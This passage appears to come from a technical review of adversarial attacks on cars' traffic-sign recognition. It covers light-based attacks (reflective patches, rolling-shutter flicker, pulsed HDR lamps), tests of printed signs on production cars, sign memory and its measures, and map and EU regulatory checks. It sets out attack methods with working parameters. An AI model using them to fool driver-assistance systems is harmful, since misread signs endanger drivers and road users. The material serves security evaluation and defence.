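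A reflective patch on a sign could use the victim's headlights as the trigger. By day, a patch that matched the sign's colour would be hard to spot. At night, the sign's retroreflective sheeting sends the headlight beam back towards the car, so a patch that returns much more or much less light than the sheeting shows up as a bright or dark shape. The attacker doesn't need to be present, but the patch would have little effect by day or on a sign that street lamps already light well.

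The camera's height above the headlamps also matters, because sheeting returns light towards the headlamps in a narrow cone. A windscreen camera may sit 0.6 metres above them. Seen from the sign, the angle between lamp and camera is then about 1.1 degrees at 30 metres and 3.4 degrees at 10 metres. A patch that relies on strong reflection should therefore weaken as the car approaches and the sign grows larger in the image. The driver's eyes are near the camera, so the driver would probably see the shape too. These conclusions are inferred from optics, and measuring a success rate would require a road test.

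### Flicker timed to the sensor's rows

Most car cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture one row after another from top to bottom. In the camera that Guo and colleagues tested, each of the 1,088 rows starts 30 microseconds after the one above, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. A lamp that changes colour within that time produces horizontal stripes across the picture. Guo and colleagues' system, GhostStripe, shines such a lamp on the sign. People can't see flicker faster than about 50 to 90 times a second, so the light looks steady to them.

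The exposure time limits how many stripes fit on a sign. If the sign covers N rows, each row starts t_ro after the previous one, and each collects light for t_exp, the number of distinct stripes is roughly

N × t_ro ÷ t_exp

With the tested lens, a 0.75-metre sign 20 metres away covers about 150 rows, which the sensor scans in 4.5 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond exposure allows four or five stripes across the sign, but at 4 milliseconds they blur into about one. Laboratory tests on a 1:10 model road fit this estimate. The attack worked well at exposures of up to about 1.3 milliseconds, worked only within the full-scale equivalent of 17.5 metres at 2 milliseconds, and never produced the intended label at 4 milliseconds.

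The stripes also have to stay in the same place on the sign. They roll up or down the picture unless the flicker repeats at exactly the camera's frame rate, and the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches. GhostStripe therefore tracks the car with a roadside rangefinder and keeps adjusting the lamp. The basic version can't control where on the sign the pattern starts, so the attacker can't choose which wrong label the sign gets. A second version can control the starting point, but it needs a sensor clamped around the power cable of the car's camera. Guo and colleagues suggest somebody could fit the sensor during servicing.

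The researchers tested both versions outdoors on a partly cloudy day, with a car approaching a stop sign at about 10 km/h. The camera was one that Baidu specifies for its Apollo driving system, but the sign classifier was the researchers' own. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the basic version caused an error in 81.5% of frames on average. The targeted version produced "priority road" in 83.2%. The paper's headline figures of 94% and 97% come from the best runs. A lamp that flickered without the careful timing caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong label kept changing. Speeds of up to 30 km/h made no clear difference.

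The flicker attack works only in narrow conditions. Direct sunlight of over 100,000 lux can overwhelm the lamp's light, while in darkness cameras use longer exposures, which blur the stripes. In the SLAP experiments, a webcam lengthened its exposure from 9 to 33 milliseconds as the light fell from 600 to 120 lux, and either exposure would blur the stripes completely. Car cameras probably keep exposures shorter to avoid motion blur, but the attack still seems best suited to moderate daylight. It also works on only one car at a time, and the attacker needs the camera's specifications and at least a working copy of the classifier. A camera that exposes all its rows at once would not record the stripes.

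### Pulses against merged exposures

A single exposure often can't capture both a bright sky and a dark road, so many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one picture. This form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging relies on the light staying the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, exploited this by aiming a pulsed lamp at the camera. They cite a sensor design whose exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The longest catches several pulses and the shortest may catch none, so the exposures give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness.

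The lamp can make the merged picture darker. On a home security camera, steady light raised the median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2, while pulsed light of similar strength lowered it to 9.0. Compared with steady light, the pulses turned 34% of that camera's frames and 50% of an iPhone's almost black. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. A camera that doesn't merge exposures also darkened severely in about 30% of frames, so HDR can't fully explain the darkening.

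The researchers then tried the attack on a comma 3X, a device that owners add to ordinary cars to run the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead at a height of 1.5 metres. A traffic cone became much darker in 23% of frames, and OpenPilot's display stopped showing a planned path. The speed limit sign had glare around it, but it became brighter in every frame and its measured contrast with the background rose. The researchers didn't measure whether any software misread the sign, so the test shows damage to the picture but provides no evidence yet of a successful attack on sign recognition.

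It would also be hard to repeat on a moving car. At 25 mph, a car covers those 3 metres in about a quarter of a second, and the lamp is in its path. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight even the strongest lamp changed the output by only 3.5% from 4 metres away. On the iPhone, 27 lux of ambient light, roughly that of a well-lit street, removed about 90% of the brightness change seen in darkness. Domeke and colleagues don't expect the attack to work on sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same time. For other cameras, they suggest discarding any exposure that is inconsistent with the rest, which cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13% in a simulation.

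### Light compared with print

| Attack | How long it lasts | What a driver may notice | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Until somebody removes it | Odd marks or a strange sign | Production cars |
| Phantom sign | A fraction of a second or longer | A brief image of a sign | Tesla Model X, Mobileye 630 |
| Projected pattern | While the projector runs | Coloured light on the sign | Research models, filmed from a moving car |
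| Shadow | Seconds to minutes, perhaps daily | An ordinary shadow | Research classifier, moving camera |
| Infrared | While the lamp runs | Nothing on the sign | Research models |
| Timed flicker | One car's approach | A lamp that lights the sign | Research classifier, camera in a moving car |
| Pulsed light | While the lamp runs | A bright lamp aimed at the car | Parked car, no misread sign measured |

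An attack that uses light leaves no mark on the sign, so an inspector who arrives an hour later may find nothing. It can also target one car, whereas a patch affects every car that passes and is more likely to attract complaints. But the equipment usually has to be near the sign during the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 projector would work from up to 7.5 metres away, and one costing over $44,000 from 13 metres. Somebody has to bring the projector, power it and take it away. In their January 2020 paper, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues gave the risk of exposing the attacker's identity as the reason nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild. If the car stores its video, the recording could also preserve a phantom or a purple patch.

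A hacked billboard avoids most of that risk because the attacker can work remotely. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes a printed equivalent. The attacker breaks into a printing company's network and hides a traffic sign in an advertisement before it is printed. The attacker doesn't have to visit the site, but the finished poster stays up as evidence.

Neither light-based attacks nor printed stickers are clearly cheaper. Casting a shadow takes only cardboard, and the torch used in the infrared attack costs less than $50, so both are comparable in price to a sticker, but a projector costs far more.

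Among these light attacks, only phantoms have made production driver-assistance systems report a false sign, using plain pictures of signs. The computed patterns have caused errors in research models. The Tesla result dates from 2020, and Tesla has since changed its computers and software, so a current car might react differently to the same billboard.

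## Tests on production cars and the effect of sign memory

Printed signs have fooled production cars since at least 2019. For several years, each team tested only one car, so nobody could tell whether that car was typical. A later study of four car models found that most printed attacks failed, and that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it. This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to plant a fake one.

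### Tests on a single car

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of altering attacks on an unnamed production car. The researchers, who worked for the car electronics maker Harman, computed their patterns on their own classifiers and at first expected fewer than 5% to work on the car's unknown software. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked would have been slow and expensive, so they screened the candidates on a television.

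The researchers showed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on a screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. They then ran the photographs through a classifier that had not been used to compute the alterations. It misclassified about 100 of the signs in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean sign correctly. The researchers picked a smaller set of these by eye, partly for how little the changes showed, and printed them at full size.

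They put the prints among ordinary signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. They read the recogniser's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

That 40% is a share of signs that had already passed a demanding test, so it doesn't measure how often an unscreened pattern would work. It does show that an attacker with time to screen many patterns can find some that work reliably on an unknown system. The count also includes signs that made the recogniser freeze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failed attack when the car ignored an altered sign, because ignoring a tampered sign is a reasonable response. The same outcome would count as a success in a test of hiding attacks.

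*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced the FTE attack, includes a test on an unnamed 2021 car that recognizes only speed limit signs. The researchers checked the car's display after it had passed a 40 sign and found that both a hiding attack and an altering attack on the sign had worked.

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) got an appearing attack to work on one Tesla model. They used a text-to-image model to draw stop signs without some of their usual features, without using a detector to adjust the pictures. Ma and colleagues later tested pictures made this way on eight research detectors. On average, the detectors reported a stop sign 15.3% of the time when the picture lacked the word "STOP" and 45.8% when it had the word. But 68% of people also saw a real stop sign in the pictures with the word, so those pictures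 are more like odd-looking stop signs than disguised ones.

Wang and colleagues asked both these later teams about their car tests and learned that each attack had been tried only once. One success shows that an attack can work but gives almost no indication of how often it does.

### Four cars on a parking roof

For their own study of commercial systems, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but under an agreement with the makers, the team doesn't reveal which four it tested or which result belongs to which car. Car 1 reads stop signs, Car 2 reads both stop signs and speed limits, and Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits.

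The tests covered five pairings of a car with either a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The team tried three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on each pairing. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and ran each of the 30 combinations of pairing, attack and surrogate three times.

None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 60.5% of frames (published figure 63.5%), SIB in 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results that followed.

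The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, farther than the car could detect an unaltered one, and the car approached at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. An attack failed if the car's display showed the stop sign before the car reached it, or the correct speed limit as the car passed the speed limit sign.

All four cars displayed the clean signs every time. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, succeeded in all three runs against Car 2's recognition of the stop sign. Both attacks failed on the same car when the surrogates were swapped. No attack worked on Car 2's recognition of the 25 mph sign, and FTE, which had fooled the 2021 car, fooled none of these four.

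The overall success rate is 2 in 30, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported success rates on unknown models of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. (The RP2 figure is apparently for stickers, since the full poster had reached 40.2%.)

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% looks larger than it is. The original papers counted frames, while the roof test counted whole approaches. FTE also contributes more than half of the 51.6%, and the rebuilt FTE did much worse on unknown models than the original, hiding a stop sign from six other research detectors in only 35.7% of frames. The three rebuilt attacks averaged 39.1% on those detectors, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 6.67%.

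Three runs per combination is a small number. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, three straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed much, because the results never varied within a combination and every approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign. They also had a practical reason to stop at three. Testing the 14 signs took over two hours per car, and they estimate that 30 runs of each would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. The failures are more convincing taken together, because in each of the four pairings where the attacks failed, they failed in all 18 runs.

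The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including one that was not tested, and assumes that all of a brand's models read signs in the same way. Excluding only the untested brand reduces the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was.

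Nobody outside the company knows why Car 2 was so easy to fool. Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms, or that the software may lag behind current research models because car makers take years to bring new designs into production. They reported the weakness to the maker.

### Signs that a car remembers

To find a reason for the many failures, the team tested how long each car keeps a sign in memory. They kept the car still, showed it a roadside sign for 1 to 3 seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

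Cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the speed limit as they passed the empty spot. Car 2 kept the stop sign on its display until it reached the spot, then removed it. Each of these cars behaved the same way in every run, even after a full minute. Car 1 did not retain the stop sign in any run.

Three of the four cars use spatial memorisation, which means they store a sign's meaning and location for far longer than ordinary tracking would. Nobody tested a wait of more than 60 seconds, but that hardly matters when a car's approach to a sign takes a few seconds.

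Sign memory lets a car retain a speed limit it has read, even if a lorry then blocks its view before it reaches the sign. Because a clear view of perhaps a second is enough for the car to store a sign, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only for that long.

In the slides for their study, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an approach split into two halves. If a pattern hides the sign throughout one half but never in the other, the success rate over all frames is 50%, but the attack never succeeds because the car stores the sign while it is visible. If a fake sign fools the recogniser in only one half, the success rate over all frames is again 50%, but the attack always succeeds because the car stores the fake.

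### From single frames to whole approaches

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = ∏ (fᵢ)^(d ÷ (n v t))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d ÷ (n v t))

Here d is the distance from which the recogniser can detect a clean sign. Researchers divide that distance into n equal segments and measure the attack's success rate over the frames in each one, giving f₁ to fₙ. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all n segments are multiplied together. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time the car must see a sign to store it.

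The car travels v × t metres in time t, so it has d ÷ (v × t) chances to store the sign over the whole approach. Dividing this by n gives the exponent, which is the number of chances in one segment. SysHA multiplies the success rates because a hiding attack has to succeed at every chance. SysAA is 1 minus the probability that the fake sign fails at every chance.

At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres per second. If it needs 0.45 seconds to store a sign, it covers 6 metres in that time, so a 30-metre approach gives it five chances to store one. A hiding attack has to work in all five 6-metre segments, so one that works 90% of the time in each segment succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59% of approaches. An appearing attack has to work in only one segment, so one that works 20% of the time in each succeeds in 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of approaches, which makes it the more dangerous attack for this car.

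If hiding and appearing attacks have equal success rates in every segment, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because hiding must work at every chance and appearing only once. The gap is widest when each rate is 50%. With five chances, hiding then succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and appearing in 96.9%. The gap closes as the rates approach 0% or 100%.

The team printed stop signs for the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors over the last 30 metres, and calculated both kinds of rate. They tested each attack on the same detector used to compute it.

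| Attack and detector | Average over frames | SysHA | Weakest 5-metre stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% at 5–10 m |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 56.6% at 5–10 m |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% at 15–20 m |

If a car remembers the signs it detects, the success of a hiding attack is limited mostly by the distances at which the attack works least well. The FTE attack hid the sign in 88.9% of frames in the last 5 metres, but by then such a car would almost certainly have stored it.

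SysHA also reduces the effect of distant frames, in which YOLO v2 missed even a clean stop sign in the earlier roadside test. RP2 scores 99.9% at 20 to 25 metres and 100% at 25 to 30, which raises its frame average but barely changes the product, because both scores are at or near 1.

The exact SysHA values are less reliable than the general pattern because they depend heavily on t. The memory experiment shows only that one second is long enough for a car to store a sign, so the team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, SIB's measured rates give a SysHA of about 70% if the car needs a full second, 50% if it needs half a second and 3% if it needs a tenth. The published 45.1% is an average over these different possibilities and may not be close to the value for any real car.

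Multiplying the rates also treats the chances as independent, which they probably aren't. A pattern that fools a recogniser at 20 metres is more likely than average to fool it at 15 metres, because the print and the lighting are the same. In the extreme case, a print works for a whole approach or not at all, so the 90% hiding attack in the example would succeed in 90% of approaches and the 20% appearing attack in 20%. The true rate for a given car lies between these figures and those from the formulas, so between 59% and 90% for the hiding attack and between 20% and 67% for the appearing attack.

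Accounting for sign memory can reverse which attack appears better. Measured frame by frame, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack on the model SIB targeted. When Wang and colleagues included memory, the hiding attack scored 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. On the six other detectors, they scored 12.4% and 64.2% respectively.

Sign memory also means that some refinements add little to an attack. Adding SIB's nested design to an RP2 appearing attack raised its average per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because a car with memory would already have stored the simpler fake sign on nearly every approach.

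The same asymmetry applies to defences. A filter against hiding attacks helps if it makes the sign visible for about a second at any point as the car approaches, whereas a filter against fake signs has to work throughout the approach.

### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason why so many attacks failed on production cars. Their best evidence comes from the six research detectors that the attackers had not used as surrogates. On those detectors, the three hiding attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% when measured frame by frame, but only 12.6% when measured by SysHA, which accounts for memory. The lower figure is not far from the 6.67% measured on production cars.

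The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. Car 1 showed no memory of the stop sign, yet resisted all six attacks on it. Car 2 remembered both stop signs and 25 mph signs, and was the only car that an attack fooled. Because it remembered both kinds, memory can't explain why it missed altered stop signs but read every altered 25 mph sign. That difference must come from elsewhere in its software, most likely the recogniser.

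The scoring rule may explain part of Car 1's result. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the display showed the sign before the car passed it, presumably even briefly. If so, one good detection was enough to defeat the attack, just as it would have been if Car 1 had sign memory. A single brief detection might help less if the car had to brake for the sign.

The slow approach also made the sign harder to hide. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances at the lower speed and fewer than 4 at the higher one. A pattern that prevents storage 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 9% of approaches at 5 mph, but in 68% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore succeed more often on a road.

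For the same reason, the similarity between 12.6% and 6.67% is partly a coincidence. The team calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph, and the formula would give a much lower number at 5 mph. The low speed also makes Car 2's result more worrying, because the two successful patterns had to keep the sign hidden for most of a very long approach, three times in a row.

A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the patterns may have had almost no effect on the cars' unknown software. The cars would then have recognised the signs for nearly the whole approach and would not have needed sign memory. A test that checks only the final display can't distinguish this from an attack that worked for most of the approach and then failed for a second. Maps can't be the reason, because the signs stood on a parking roof for only an afternoon and were not on any map.

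The memory experiment could help to show why an attack failed. Researchers could park the car 40 metres from an altered sign, uncover the sign for a second, cover it again and drive past. Repeating this from 30, 20 and 10 metres would show at which distances the car stores the sign. If the car stores it from every distance, the pattern doesn't work on that car, but if it does so from only one, an otherwise good attack failed because of sign memory.

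### Fake signs on two more cars

If sign memory helps appearing attacks, they should work better on production cars than hiding attacks do, and the newest published test fits that prediction. Ma and colleagues tried their DiffSign posters on two cars from unnamed leading brands. Because one of the cars doesn't read stop signs, they focused on a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign. They also used a fake "children crossing" sign on one of the cars.

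The team drove each car past the poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster directly ahead in some tests and off to the side in others. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass, the team drove the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear so that one success could not carry over into the next run. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of passes, which is about one miss in a few sets of ten.

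At least one car displayed a limit of 5 km/h, even though that is very low for a public road. Some Chinese signs show this number, so a list of valid limits like the one the Mobileye unit seemed to use wouldn't block it.

Sign memory cannot explain all of the difference between 97% and 6.67%. DiffSign was already much better than older attacks at fooling unfamiliar research models, in tests that did not involve any car's memory. The two studies also used different cars and different signs. A fair comparison would test a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same method on the same car, but nobody seems to have published one.

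Ma and colleagues also argue that, because of sign memory, their fake stop sign would succeed every time at night, although it fooled the research detector in only 47.8% of frames. The argument is plausible, since five independent chances at that rate would give a SysAA of 96%. It remains a prediction, because they tested the cars only in sunshine and without the fake stop sign.

| Test | Cars | Attack | Attempts | Result |
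|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One, unnamed | Altering, speed limits | Several laps | About 40% of the screened signs worked |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | One, 2021 model | Hiding and altering, a 40 sign | One each | Both worked |
| Sato and colleagues | One Tesla model | Appearing, stop sign | One | Worked |
| Wang and colleagues | Four, 2023 and 2024 models | Hiding, stop and 25 mph signs | Three per combination | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
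| Ma and colleagues | Two, unnamed | Appearing, 5 km/h and "children crossing" | Ten per scenario | 97% of passes |

The results in the table are less contradictory than they look, because the studies differed in which results they included. Teams that tested a single car reported attacks they could get to work, and a team whose attack failed on its only car would have had little to publish. Wang and colleagues chose their attacks in advance and reported every failure.

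### What a display leaves open

In a test by the security company McAfee, a car misread an altered sign and changed its speed as a result. The tests above checked only the recogniser's output, in most cases on the dashboard display. That is enough for a car that only informs its driver. If a car brakes or adjusts its speed by itself, the display does not always indicate how it will respond. The software may detect a sign but not show it because its confidence is low, or show a sign that the speed control does not use.

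The timing of the display can also hide late recognition. Cars 2, 3 and 4 showed a speed limit only as they passed the sign, whether they had first recognised it 40 metres away or 5. Late recognition matters little for a speed limit, but a car travelling at 25 mph that first recognises a stop sign 5 metres away cannot stop in time. The attack may still count as a failure because the car displayed the sign.

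Wang and colleagues did not test altering attacks, and the effect of sign memory on these is harder to predict. For example, a recogniser might misread an altered 25 mph sign as 45 mph from far away but read it correctly from nearby. A car that keeps the first reading it stores will then display 45, while a car that replaces earlier readings with later ones will display 25. A pattern that works only at close range would reverse these results. With an altered stop sign, a car that updates its memory might switch between two signs as it approaches, or show both at once, and researchers would first have to decide whether that counts as fooling the driver.

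The same printed sign could therefore fool one car on every approach and another car on none, even if both recognisers made the same mistakes. Either rule could explain why the altered signs on the Negev track gave nearly the same result lap after lap. Testers could find out which rule a car follows with a small change to the memory experiment. They would show the parked car a 45 sign, replace it with a 25 sign in the same place, and drive past.

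## Checking a sign against maps, surroundings and the image itself

A car whose LiDAR and radar can't read a sign can still check the camera's reading against a map, which may store the speed limit for that road. Software can also check whether the reading fits the sign's size, position and surroundings, and test whether it depends on one small part of the image. None of these checks requires new signs. *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to detect tampering with machine-readable codes, but those codes would require new signs.

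### When the map and the camera disagree

Before the software can compare a reading with a map, it has to work out which stored sign the camera has detected. In *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021), the software estimates where the detected sign stands and searches for a stored sign of the same type within a set distance of that point. If it finds none, it reports a change. In the paper's trials, the software correctly found that four signs had gone and six were still there, but it missed a roadworks sign. It also reported a no-parking sign and a T-junction sign that were missing from the stored data.

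Under this rule, a hiding attack looks like a removed sign, an appearing attack looks like a new sign, and an altering attack looks like a replaced sign. Road crews legitimately remove, add and replace signs, so a mismatch shows that the map or the camera is wrong, but not which one.

If the map stores a limit of 30 km/h and the camera reads 80, the car could follow the map, follow the camera or take the lower limit. The table shows the result of each rule in this case and in the reverse case, where the map stores 80 and the camera reads 30.

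| Situation | Map | Camera | Follow the map | Follow the camera | Take the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, true limit 30 | 30 | 80 | Correct | 50 km/h too high | Correct |
| Stale map, true limit 80 | 30 | 80 | 50 km/h too low | Correct | 50 km/h too low |
| Roadworks, true limit 30 | 80 | 30 | 50 km/h too high | Correct | Correct |
| Fake sign, true limit 80 | 80 | 30 | Correct | 50 km/h too low | 50 km/h too low |

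A car that takes the lower of the map and camera limits never adopts too high a limit as long as one of them is right. But anyone with a convincing fake "30" sign can then slow every passing car on an 80 road, and a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind. The rule also fails when both sources are wrong. If roadworks have cut the limit from 80 to 50 and an attacker hides the temporary sign, the map still gives 80 and the camera can't detect the new limit.

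Stop signs raise the same problem. A car that stops when either its map shows a stop sign or its camera detects one will resist a hiding attack wherever the map includes the sign, but it will also stop for a fake. If the car requires both to agree, it will ignore fakes along with any genuine stop signs installed since the last map update.

Maps are least useful where speed limits vary. An electronic motorway sign may show 80 in the morning rush and 120 at noon, so a single stored limit is wrong for part of the day and the car has to rely on its camera.

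Permanent changes are much rarer. Lambert and Hays (2022), in *Trust, but Verify*, searched thousands of hours of recordings from a fleet of autonomous vehicles for places where the real world no longer matched the detailed map. They found so few that they trained their software mostly on maps they had falsified themselves, and it could also recognise real changes. This rarity helps a car that follows its map, but it leaves engineers with few real examples for teaching a car to tell a new sign from a false one.

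A car could also weigh the two sources by how often each is wrong:

odds of 80 against 30 = [P(limit is 80) × P(camera reads 80 if it is 80)] ÷ [P(limit is 30) × P(camera reads 80 if it is 30)]

Here P(limit is 80) and P(limit is 30) are the chances of each limit when the map stores 30. Suppose the map is right 95% of the time and there is a 0.5% chance that the limit has changed to 80. Suppose also that the camera reads a real 80 correctly 95% of the time and mistakes a 30 for an 80 only 0.1% of the time. These numbers are invented but plausible. The odds are then (0.005 × 0.95) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001), or 5 to 1 in favour of the camera's reading of 80.

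So a car tuned on ordinary errors would accept the attacker's 80, because its camera hardly ever makes that mistake without an attack. Allowing for attacks makes little difference, since if one sign in 100,000 has been altered, the 0.1% only rises to 0.101%. The result would change much only if the car had some other reason to doubt an 80 on that road.

### What European law asks of the camera and the map

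*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for ISA. It allows cameras, maps and signals from roadside infrastructure as sources for the speed limit. The car has to determine the limit no later than two seconds after passing a numbered sign. At 80 km/h, it travels 44 metres in that time.

For approval, the car drives a route of about 400 km, at least 15% of it in darkness. It must have the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance, so it could show a wrong limit for about 40 km and still pass. It must also have the correct limit for 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar. The car doesn't have to account for limits that depend on the weather or the time of day, and may assume the most common condition.

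A separate test of numbered signs is more relevant to conflicts with the map. The testers choose at least three signs, including an electronic one, and the map must not contain their positions at the start. On a public road, the signs must differ from the usual ones or be temporarily modified. The test is meant to check that the car recognises roadworks signs. But to pass, the car has to accept an unexpected sign that contradicts the map, and it would also encounter such a sign in an appearing or altering attack.

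Cars that ignored every sign that conflicted with the map would fail this test. Cars that took the lower of the two limits would fail whenever the testers chose a sign with a limit above the one stored in the map. The requirements for determining the limit list camera and map data as possible inputs without ranking them, but in practice the test pushes makers to favor the sign, as does the recital that gives a real numbered sign precedence over other information in the vehicle.

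The rules cover tampering in much less detail. The performance requirements apply to signs of standard design, size and position that have no significant damage, and the European Commission counts vandalism as damage. A car that misread every sign with an adversarial sticker could probably still gain approval. The same conditions leave some room for defences, because a manufacturer could design the system to reject signs of the wrong size or in an odd place without failing the standard tests.

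Manufacturers that rely on maps must offer updates at least once a year, free of charge for the first seven years. A compliant map can therefore predate most current roadworks. When the system has no speed limit to show for one of the reasons listed in the regulation, it must tell the driver and may display an assumed limit with a question mark. A similar display would suit an unresolved conflict between map and camera in a car with a driver, but not in a robotaxi.

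### How often the combination is wrong without an attack

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recently drove three cars with ISA for just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, Thatcham measured accuracy over distance, as the EU does, and also checked whether each car showed the correct limit whenever the limit changed.

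| Car | Correct over distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three pass the EU's 90% threshold, although the MG was wrong at 25.7% of the speed limit changes and over 8.7% of the distance. The share of distance can be lower because a wrong limit often doesn't last until the next change. If each wrong stretch began at a missed change, and the changes were evenly spaced, the average error lasted about a third of the way to the next one (8.7 ÷ 25.7). A later repeater sign or the map presumably corrected it.

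Thatcham allowed delays of up to two seconds, so these errors are not just slow readings. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that Thatcham estimates the three systems make up only 10% of those in new cars. Other systems may do better or worse.

The errors partly reflect the weaknesses of each source. Thatcham's engineers told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED speed limit signs. The Tesla's wrong limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW made fewer errors but larger ones. The testers also saw readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times, none of which is a legal limit in the UK. Checking readings against a list of permitted limits would have removed these, so at least some current cars apparently lack even this simple check, or apply it badly.

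Other tests are reassuring on some points but too small to be conclusive. In *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, Yan, Zhang and Zhang (2024) tested one car, which met the EU requirements but recognised signs later at higher speeds. The safety rating body Euro NCAP (2025) states in its truck protocol that its speed assistance test isn't meant to give statistically significant evidence of accuracy across Europe. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP is extending its test drive for cars from 60 miles to about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

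Routine errors make an attack harder to notice. When a car gets one speed limit change in ten wrong on an ordinary road, neither its driver nor its maker will suspect tampering each time a limit looks odd.

### Whether a sign belongs where it is

Some context checks need nothing but the camera and the car's own speed. A stationary sign grows in the picture in a predictable way as the car approaches. If the sign is s₁ pixels wide in one picture and s₂ pixels wide after the car has travelled a distance d towards it, its distance at the first picture was

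D = d × s₂ ÷ (s₂ − s₁)

At 25 mph, a car covers 11.2 metres in a second. If a sign grows from 50 to 80 pixels wide in that time, it was 11.2 × 80 ÷ 30, or about 30 metres, away at the start of that second. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, the sign's real width is 50 × 30 ÷ 2,000 = 0.75 metres, the normal size. A miniature sign in an advertisement or a giant one on a billboard would give a very different width. The same calculation gives the sign's height above the road.

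Tracking a sign's size from frame to frame also catches signs that move. Kia's owner's manual page *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the function may go wrong when a sign is attached to another vehicle. A speed limit sticker on a lorry travelling at the car's speed stays the same size in the picture, whereas a roadside sign grows as the car approaches it.

The measurement takes time, however. At 25 mph, a sign 30 metres away grows by about 2 pixels in a tenth of a second, so an error of one pixel can ruin the estimate. After one second it has grown by 30 pixels, and the same error hardly matters. The EU rules require correct readings only of signs that stay in unobstructed view for at least one second, so a car could wait that long and still comply. It would then ignore a phantom shown for 125 milliseconds, but also a genuine sign visible for less than a second, for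 example between two lorries.

Height is a weaker test than size because temporary roadworks signs often stand close to the ground. A strict height rule would reject them exactly where the map is out of date. A normal-sized fake mounted at the normal height passes both tests. The DiffSign posters that fooled two production cars were 60 cm wide, a believable size for a sign.

Kia also mentions signs between a main road and an exit. Such a sign is genuine and correctly placed, but it applies to only one of the two roads. To tell which one, the car has to know which lane it is in, and a position error of a few metres is enough to make it choose the wrong road. An attacker could exploit this by turning an unaltered sign slightly towards the wrong road.

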